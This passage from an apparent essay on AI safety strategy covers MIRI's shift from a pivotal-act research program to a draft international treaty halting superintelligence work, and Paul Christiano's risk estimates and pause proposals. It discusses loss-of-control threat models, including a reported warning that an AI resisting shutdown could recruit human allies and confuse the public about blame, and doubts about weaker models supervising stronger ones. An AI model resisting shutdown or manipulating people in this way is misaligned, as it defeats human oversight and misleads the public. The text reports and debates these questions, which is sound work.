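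The same results may also leave less time. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than were made in the previous decade. He called this an "extremely alarming warning shot" for many people and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. That research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but it attracts far more money and attention.

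If it does go the same way, people will have more work to check and be less able to follow it. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow. They would then have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems' work.

### Where MIRI and Christiano stand now

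MIRI no longer plans to build an AI for a pivotal act. From 2017 it ran a research program aimed at building the least powerful aligned AI that could perform one, and by the end of 2020 it had said publicly that the program had largely failed. MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research into building smarter-than-human AI safely until about 2022, and has more recently worked on warning about the race to build it.

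Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop that race. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, he says his 2025 book with Nate Soares would be a success if it led to an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and he calls anything else "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

MIRI's governance researchers have drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without risks such as extinction. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. He compared it to past arms control agreements.

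This is close to a pivotal act performed by people. It would serve the same purpose as the example of destroying GPUs, but nobody would have to approve a plan from a mind whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Inspectors would face hard questions, such as how to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, but people can investigate those questions.

The treaty also fits *AGI Ruin* fairly well. *AGI Ruin* argues in item 4 that if powerful groups all hold back, they only delay the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. The draft's limits on training and research are meant to meet much of that condition. If no AI can be both pivotal and safe, as item 7 claims, stopping is the main option left.

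A working halt would also make modest uses of AI far more valuable. In an interview some years ago, Christiano said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If people reject every AI decision they don't understand, he said, they permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. That could be fatal when rivals are racing ahead. Under a halt, people could limit themselves to the work they were able to check without falling behind.

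In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will doesn't yet exist. They add that further advances in AI could make it less effective. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, is more hopeful about coordination. In an interview that Tom Reed summarized in August 2026, he suggested that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to substantially slow the most advanced AI development. He also thought a pause would do little harm to the economy, because people could spend years learning to use the AI systems they already have.

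Christiano has also moved towards favouring a slowdown. In September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that reducing it to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. By November he described the risk over the next year as closer to 10% than to 1%.

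That month Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his argument that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Waiting could also make a later halt harder to enforce. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI resisting shutdown could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the AI, a company or the government was to blame.

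Christiano and MIRI now agree that people should slow AI development before it produces a superintelligence, but they differ on what comes next. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until the danger is gone, and Yudkowsky would use the time to make people more intelligent. Christiano still sees a large role for AI systems in solving alignment, as he did in 2022, but he is less confident now. He told Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out the answer during a period of very fast progress. He puts the chance that his own organization's theoretical research succeeds nearer to 10% than to 50%.

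That hope depends on people being able to tell whether the AI systems' answer is right. Christiano said in one of his November lectures that nobody has yet shown that less capable models can effectively supervise more capable ones, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.
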